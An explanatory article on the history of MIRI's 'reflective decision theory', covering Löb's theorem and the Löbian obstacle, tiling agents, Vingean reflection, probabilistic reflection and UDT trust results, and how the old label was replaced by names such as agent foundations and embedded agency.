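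1. If S is provable, then so is □S → P. And if S is provable, T can also prove that it is, which gives □S. Together these yield a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
2. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □S → P.
3. That is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S, and it can therefore prove □S.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

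Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action achieves its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor with the same rule and the same T. Let W(*b*) mean "action *b* achieves the goal". The agent can't tell which action the successor will choose, but it can read the successor's code, so it can prove that □W(*b*) will hold for whichever *b* the successor chooses. To approve the successor, it must infer W(*b*) from □W(*b*), and since it doesn't know *b*, it needs □W(*b*) → W(*b*) for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves all of these also proves W(*b*) for every action, including destroying the agent's own hardware. So the agent either cannot approve a copy of itself by this argument or would approve any action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

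Commenters on *AI reflection problem* discussed two possible solutions. In the first, which Wei Dai had suggested about seven years earlier, the agent need only prove that its successor proves the same statements as it does. This is trivial for an identical successor but, as one commenter replied, it lets the agent copy only its theorem prover, not its decision rule. The agent can show that the successor's actions are good if T is consistent, but it can't show that they are good without that assumption.

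The other proposal was to split the AI into two programs. A fixed outer program searches for proofs and may replace the inner program, which acts in the world. The outer program then never has to trust a new version of itself. However, the inner program's actions might alter or destroy the outer program. If the outer program takes this into account, it has to reason about itself after all.

The Gödel machine has the same problem. Before it rewrites itself, it must prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that it cannot do this, because it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, and its present self might happen to find the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

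### A ladder of weaker theories

One workaround gives each successor a weaker theory than its builder. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

Suppose an agent using T₃ considers a successor that uses T₂. The successor will take an action *b* only if T₂ proves W(*b*). T₃'s extra axioms let the agent infer W(*b*) from the existence of such a proof, so it approves the successor. Löb's theorem does not block this inference, because the agent uses T₃ to trust T₂, not to trust T₃ itself. The agent could also approve a successor using T₁ or T₀. If each successor is one level lower, the T₂ agent builds a T₁ agent, which builds a T₀ agent. The T₀ agent has no axioms for trusting any theory in the sequence, including its own, so it cannot approve another rewrite by this argument. It can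 still take actions whose results it can prove directly.

Fallenstein and Soares started at level 7, which allows seven rewrites, and did not find the result very satisfactory. A designer could start at level one trillion and might never reach the bottom in practice. But each program would still have to trust fewer proofs than the one that built it, even though the purpose of rewriting was to build more capable programs. The rewriting would also eventually have to stop, whether or not the next rewrite was safe.

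Simply letting the agent trust its own theory leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. An agent that uses ZFC alone can't trust its later self enough to justify waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle is therefore partly a protection, and any way around it has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

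Fallenstein found a more promising construction in 2013, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true things. Each theory can prove that the next is reliable about certain statements, so an agent can approve rewrites indefinitely. This works only for statements of the form "for every time *t*, such-and-such holds", where a computer could check each case, for example "up to time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world". "Someone will press the button eventually" does not have this form, so the construction does not justify the agent in putting off pressing it. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to apply the construction to an agent that adds up utility over time and gives later rewards less weight.

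### What the tiling paper achieved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their work on the Löbian obstacle at an institute workshop in November 2012, with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and at another in April 2013. The two released a draft that June. They called an agent "tiling" if its decision system approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They showed that technical methods could avoid the obstacle for agents that reason by proof, and extended the approach to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. They described their extension to probability and expected utility as very crude, and acknowledged in the abstract that "finding a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents remains open".

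This is a large gap, because any agent in the real world has to deal with uncertainty. Yudkowsky traced the gap to the fact that logic is monotonic and probabilistic reasoning is not. A valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, but a thousand successful tests may be good evidence that a rewrite is safe only until one learns that the suggester left out the failures. A verifier can therefore accept a proof from a suggester it does not trust, but it can't accept a selection of evidence in the same way.

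The paper also left open what an agent with limited computing power should require of a rewrite. Such an agent cannot search for the best rewrite, and accepting any that is good enough is too weak a standard. Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber's rule, which compares a rewrite with the current code, left too much unspecified.

In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reader doubted that the model was worth studying. The reader argued that one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions, and that with so many possible models, work on any one was unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model at least lets people state exactly what it cannot do. He compared the paper to an account of perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such an account is far from Deep Blue,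 IBM's chess computer, he said, but anyone who cannot give it is confused about chess. This is a good argument for starting with an unrealistic model, but it does not answer the reader's objection that this particular model may be the wrong one.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Christiano tried to get round the obstacle by replacing proof with probability. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot define truth for its own statements. Christiano's idea was that it might still describe its own probabilities. Yudkowsky gave the central principle in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013):

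if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1

In words, if the system's probability for φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does.

The statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. A system of Christiano's kind assigns it almost exactly 30%. The system is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, or within any narrower margin around 30%, but is unsure which side of 30% it falls on. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some consistent assignment of this kind exists. Christiano brought the idea to a week-long institute workshop, where the participants proved that version after version failed. The day after the workshop should have ended, they reached one that seemed to work.

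Yudkowsky said at once that this did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. The proof showed that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, and nobody had worked through an example of an agent using them to rewrite itself. Fallenstein later found that the system is subject to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as agents that use proofs.

A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also showed that such probabilities are not enough for good decisions. Let G be the statement "my probability for G is below 0.1". Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, while option B always pays 5. One permitted assignment gives G a probability of 0.1, which suggests that A is worth 9. But suppose the agent is almost certain that it will choose B. The principle does not constrain its beliefs conditional on choosing A, so its probability for G given that choice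 may be above 0.5. A then looks worse than B, so the agent chooses B, as it expected. Functional decision theory also has trouble with supposing that an agent does something it will not do, so the two problems share at least this difficulty.

### Vingean reflection

The agent in the obstacle needs general trust in its successor because it cannot foresee the successor's choices. Fallenstein and Soares made this problem the centre of a later paper, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. They called reliable reasoning about a more intelligent successor *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Its principle is that the agent must reason abstractly about its successor's actions, without predicting them in detail.

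The explanatory article *Vingean reflection* uses Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from this they concluded, with good reason, that it would try to win and would be good at it. Standard expected utility theory does not cover this kind of reasoning, because it assumes an ideal agent that can evaluate every action, including all the consequences of building a given successor. Fallenstein and Soares used formal proof to model abstract reasoning because it was the best model available, though they granted that real agents were unlikely to rely on proof alone.

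One critic with experience of program verification thought the obstacle was a distraction and that requiring a safety proof with every rewrite was enough. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but the AI chooses its own rewrites and can stick to ones that are easy to check. For instance, it might sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and check every transition between them. This would rule out some safe rewrites, which the critic considered a minor loss. Engineers already verify fairly complex systems this way.

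The reply was that work on the obstacle already assumes a proof is required. The problem is the inference from "there was a proof that this is safe" to "this is safe", not that some safe programs lack safety proofs. The critic relies on that inference to trust the first AI, and the first AI needs it to trust the second. Checking the new code in detail avoids the inference only if the checker can follow what the code will do. The first AI in a chain cannot do this for the millionth, which the 999,999th designed on principles that the first does not understand. The first AI therefore has to argue that each AI in the chain builds only safe successors, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument.

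The reply is right about the logic, but it does not show that practical systems will run into the obstacle. People trust their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound. Defenders of the research answered that ordinary human reasoning is too unreliable for billions of rewrites, and that formal proof was the only method they knew of that might be reliable enough. Their argument is plausible, but it assumes that an AI would rewrite itself that often with nothing outside it to catch mistakes. In comments that the funder Open Philanthropy published, a MIRI researcher wrote that the systems the institute had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. The research then depends less on one design, but it is also harder to say which results about theorem provers would apply to those systems.

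### Trust and the decision rule together

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to agents that maximise expected utility. They took up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which might make tiling easier to prove. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two may be the same agent at different moments. An agent that would want to replace its own decision rule does not trust itself in this sense, so finding a reflectively consistent rule is part of the problem of trust.

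Their results concern UDT 1.1, the usual name for Dai's 2010 revision of UDT, in which the agent chooses all its responses at once. Suppose that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Then for every plan that involves rewriting itself, there is an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. It may still be indifferent, and the theorem does not rule out rewriting in that case. Demski and colleagues found the result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for it to trust.

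UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but means the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask the agent twice to press a red or a green button, tell it which time it is, and erase its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability *r*, pressing red is worth 5*r* and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *r*). It therefore presses red whenever *r* is above two thirds, and would do better to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to assume that such cases don't arise.

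The most interesting theorem in *Understanding Trust* gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to rewrite itself, even though it is uncertain about what it will later do. Suppose a rewrite would force the agent to give a particular response to some later observation. Under a fairness assumption, this is worth exactly as much as a similar action without the rewrite, given that the agent would make that response anyway. That cannot be worth more than the best available pair of actions, one now and one later. If the agent also believes that its later choice will do at least as well as the best pair requires, it gains nothing by forcing the response.

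The argument depends most on the last belief. Demski and colleagues compared it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admitted that it nearly violates the principle behind Vingean reflection. They also allowed each rewrite to change only one response and to set off no further rewrites, which excludes most of what the institute meant by self-modification. They presented the theorems as sketches. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, weakens the chess-like assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge its later choice by some amount ε. A rewrite can then look better than the alternatives by at most the same ε. For trust to become complete, the error would have to shrink towards zero for all possible rewrites together as the agent learns.

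Logical uncertainty makes the problem harder. UDT tells an agent to do what it would have committed to at the start, but an agent that has barely begun to calculate has almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, so it would be foolish to commit to a policy based on them. Demski and colleagues could only conjecture which further conditions on the agent's beliefs would solve this.

### Rewrites that carry proofs

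The original design has become more practical. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) argues for programs that can rewrite themselves freely as long as every change carries a proof. Language models can now propose changes together with the proofs, and a small trusted program, the gate, checks the proofs. The language model acts as the suggester and the gate as the verifier.

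Amin's example is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can change the rules of the one below. One change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that programs which already worked still give the same results. For instance, (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it. A program can also change a gate's own criteria if the gate one level up accepts the change.

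The system works partly because it has to prove much less than Yudkowsky wanted. The proof has to show only that existing programs keep their results, not that a cleverer successor will pursue the right goals. The program that checks the proofs also stays fixed, so the system never has to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. Amin does not discuss Löb's theorem, but lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open questions and cites the logician Solomon Feferman's 1962 work on sequences of ever stronger theories. The theories T₀ to T₃ begin such a sequence.

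## How other names replaced it

Yudkowsky and his colleagues did most of this work under other names. Between 2011 and 2014 the phrase "reflective decision theory" dropped out of the institute's main descriptions of its research, and for part of that time people used it for two different problems.

### One label, two meanings

The LessWrong entry on the term first defined it as a theory that "does not cause an agent to regret having used it". Its example of regret was a causal decision theorist who takes both of Newcomb's boxes and misses the million. Contributors wrote that the topic interested the institute's researchers because an AI able to rewrite itself might change its decision algorithm when it met such a problem, and they mentioned TDT as one proposed solution. The revisions are undated, but this early text uses the abbreviation SIAI, so it probably predates the institute's 2013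 name change. Later editors cut the line about the institute's researchers, added a full account of Newcomb's problem, and presented TDT as Yudkowsky's solution without suggesting that there might be others.

This is much narrower than what the institute had meant, because it leaves out the problem of trust. The editors also suggested that a powerful AI could beat Newcomb's problem by rewriting itself so that it was committed to one box, although the institute had wanted a theory because it saw such rewriting as the problem. They kept a sentence about preserving friendly values through self-modification but did not explain how an AI might check its successor.

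Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and later ran it, used the label for the self-modification half of the subject. In *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems from late 2011 or the first half of 2012, he asked how an agent considering a radical change to its decision mechanism could make sure that its expected utility would not fall. He called the theory needed to answer this a reflective decision theory, and cited Yudkowsky's view that existing theories run into trouble here because of Löb's theorem. His list had separate items for a timeless decision theory (TDT) "with the bugs worked out" and a theory of logical uncertainty. He therefore placed TDT under a different problem from reflective decision theory, which the LessWrong editors considered TDT to have solved.

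The two problems were harder to separate than his list suggests. One of the bugs he named was the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that reasons by proof about its own code must choose between $5 and $10. Let S be the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get nothing". The agent first looks for a proof of S, and takes the $5 if it finds one. Now suppose S is provable.

1. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, so the first half of S is true.
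2. The agent does not take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement about something that does not happen counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
3. The agent's formal system can follow steps 1 and 2, so it proves that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves S, and the agent takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor, can therefore also make the agent choose badly between two sums of money. A reader of Muehlhauser's list asked whether a way round the theorem would also solve this 5-and-10 problem. Someone replied "Very likely yes", but made clear that finding the way round was the hard part.

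### What the institute called its own work

The institute had never relied much on the label. Its introductory overview, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which cites web sources consulted in January 2010, mentions Gödel machines and decision theories "that aim to be stable under self-modification" but does not give the subject a name.

In early 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. According to Karnofsky's notes, they described one branch of their work as "Decision theory, friendliness theory, etc." One of its main questions was how an AI could keep rewriting itself without changing its overall goal. That is closer to the problem of trust than to the problem of the rule, which is what most philosophers would take "decision theory" to mean. Murray added in a comment that the institute's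 visiting fellows had also been formalising and revising UDT. The old label does not appear in the notes, but this is weak evidence that the institute had dropped it, since a blogger copied the *Research Areas* page, label included, in April of that year.

By August, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) listed among the institute's key achievements *Timeless Decision Theory*, which proposed a solution to part of the reflective decision theory problem. The plan's first strategy was to solve "open research problems in Friendly AI theory", and the institute hoped to invite four to eight more research associates working on AI, decision theory and neighbouring fields. The plan does not mention reflective decision theory.

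The other part got a new name in 2013, when Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote about "tiling agents" and the "Löbian obstacle". That October, Karnofsky and the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about the institute's strategy, and MIRI (2014) published the transcript. They called the subject "reflection" and "self-modification", and the word "reflection" caused confusion. Steinhardt called human brains extremely reflective, but Yudkowsky put humans at about 2 on a scale where a bacterium scores 0 and a superintelligent machine 10. Steinhardt then explained that he had meant something more like robustness, because a brain keeps working when it loses a part.

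Steinhardt also denied that AI researchers generally recognised reflection as an important problem, and he thought statistical guarantees might be enough to make an AI safe. Yudkowsky trusted such guarantees only for new cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. He argued that an AI that had become far more intelligent would be acting in conditions nobody had tested. The concern behind the old name was still central to his plans. He expected 10% of the work on Friendly AI to go into specifying the AI's goals, and the other 90% into building the rest of the AI so that those goals survived its self-improvement.

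In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) then split the subject into separate headings. Under "decision theory" they asked what would happen if an agent took an action that its code will not produce. They wrote in a footnote that "the label of 'decision theory' is secondary" to finding a procedure that picks the best action in every setting. They made "logical uncertainty" a separate topic because they thought almost all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning would involve it.

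They used the heading "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a smarter successor, and put the Löbian obstacle under it. To show why the problem deserved its own heading, they argued that engineers could use existing verification methods to make sure a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but not to predict how an AI general would run a whole war. MIRI's list of publications includes a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares titled *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*. Its subtitle is close to what the institute had once meant by reflective decision theory.

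The agenda also had a heading for "realistic world-models", which covered AIXI's difficulty with being part of the world it predicts. In a revised version, Soares and Fallenstein kept all four headings but changed the title to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. "Agent foundations" became the usual name for the whole field and comes closest to replacing the old label, though it covers more.

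Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the name "functional decision theory" to philosophers in 2017. In 2019 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant surveyed the wider field under the name "embedded agency", the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about. They discussed Newcomb's problem under "decision theory" and trust in successors under "robust delegation".

| Part of the old subject | Later names |
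|---|---|
| Which decision rule would an agent keep? | Decision theory, with TDT, UDT and FDT as proposed answers |
| How can an agent trust its rewritten self? | Tiling agents, the Löbian obstacle, Vingean reflection, robust delegation |
| How should it reason about unfinished computations? | Logical uncertainty |
| How can it model a world that contains its own code? | Realistic world-models, embedded world-models |

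### The dispute over unpublished work

While these names were changing, outsiders complained that they could not see much of the work. Before the TDT paper came out in 2010, a LessWrong reader told Yudkowsky that TDT was "vaporware" because it was not even on a web page. The reader added that if Yudkowsky died, any advance he had not written down would be lost.

Yudkowsky answered that he had explained TDT well enough for Wei Dai and some others to understand it, and that anyone competent in philosophy who had read the books he referred to could reconstruct it from his post on its ingredients. He also thought his critics would never be satisfied. In his view, they had asked him to invent something new, and now that he had, they wanted a journal article, and would later want prominent supporters and then the agreement of the whole field.

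Another reader made a better objection, that the post gave an intuitive grasp of TDT but not enough detail for a reader to look for flaws, which ought to be the minimum for a scientific publication. Someone who tried to reconstruct a flawed theory would get stuck and not know whose fault it was. Yudkowsky replied that he already knew of some flaws, and that readers of the post could get as far as he had. His central equation contained a part he had not yet formalised, and he could not describe how to add logical uncertainty to causal graphs with the rigour of Pearl's work. He could have covered these gaps with Greek letters, as he thought causal decision theorists had done, but he considered that self-deception about how much work remained.

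This honest answer shows that the charge of vaporware was partly wrong, since the main ideas were public, but it also largely concedes the second reader's point. TDT was then a partly formal sketch, and a reader could not easily tell a flaw in the theory from a gap in the description.

The institute also left some of its work unpublished for safety reasons. Its staff told Karnofsky that releasing knowledge useful for building general AI might be dangerous and work against their mission. He was sceptical, and suggested that a team with real insight could publish or sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. He also found little in the institute's record impressive and questioned the relevance of its philosophical publications. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), Muehlhauser still wanted to keep much of the technical agenda secret, and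 compared it to the DNA of a synthetic supervirus. But he proposed that Yudkowsky spend a month writing up the problems that were safe to discuss, and that a team of researchers then present them in "mainstream academic form". He estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000. The draft on tiling agents appeared the next year as the second publication in the series "Open Problems in Friendly AI".

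### Why the old name lapsed

The institute does not appear to have announced that it was dropping the term, so any explanation has to be inferred from what its staff wrote and when.

Secrecy may have contributed to this. Yudkowsky told his critics that TDT was one of his few ideas that he could discuss openly, and he had called a constructive theory of reflective decision systems dangerous. LessWrong readers therefore heard a great deal about Newcomb's problem and much less about self-modification. It would have been natural for them to apply the institute's label to the part discussed openly, as the editors of the entry did.

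The solutions also had names. Once people could talk about TDT or UDT, they had less need of a name for the problem those theories were meant to solve. This fits the 2011 plan well, and it also fits Muehlhauser's list, where the old label was used only for the problem that had no named proposed solution. "Tiling agents" provided such a name a year or two later.

Writing for academics probably also influenced the change of names, but it explains less. Muehlhauser said in the 2013 conversation that technical research gained the institute much more traction with academics than strategic research did. Philosophers and logicians could recognise the headings "decision theory" and "logical uncertainty", but not "Vingean reflection". If the institute had wanted only familiar terms, it would probably not have named a research topic after a science-fiction writer.

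Other names seem to have replaced "reflective decision theory" mainly because the subject split in two. By 2012 the term could mean either the search for a better decision rule or the search for grounds to trust a successor, and the two problems required different tools. Readers could no longer tell from the term what a paper was about. It survived mostly where precision wasn't needed, as in Yudkowsky's biography on Edge.

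### After agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI no longer has a team working on these problems. In June 2024 it parted with its Agent Foundations researchers, who planned to continue their work independently. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had eliminated the team as part of a change of strategy.

During *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a potential donor asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations. An employee, speaking personally, defended its past work, calling the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. MIRI's research page, which Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026, opens with technical governance and says MIRI's current focus is trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI models through discussions with policymakers.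 In August and September 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team posted about verifying how much computing power AI developers use and whether society would respond to warning shots. In October, MIRI updated a memo on China's willingness to take part in global AI governance.

Other researchers still work on the old problems and still treat them as separate topics. Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists ten papers under agent foundations, which includes decision theory, and four under a separate entry for tiling agents.
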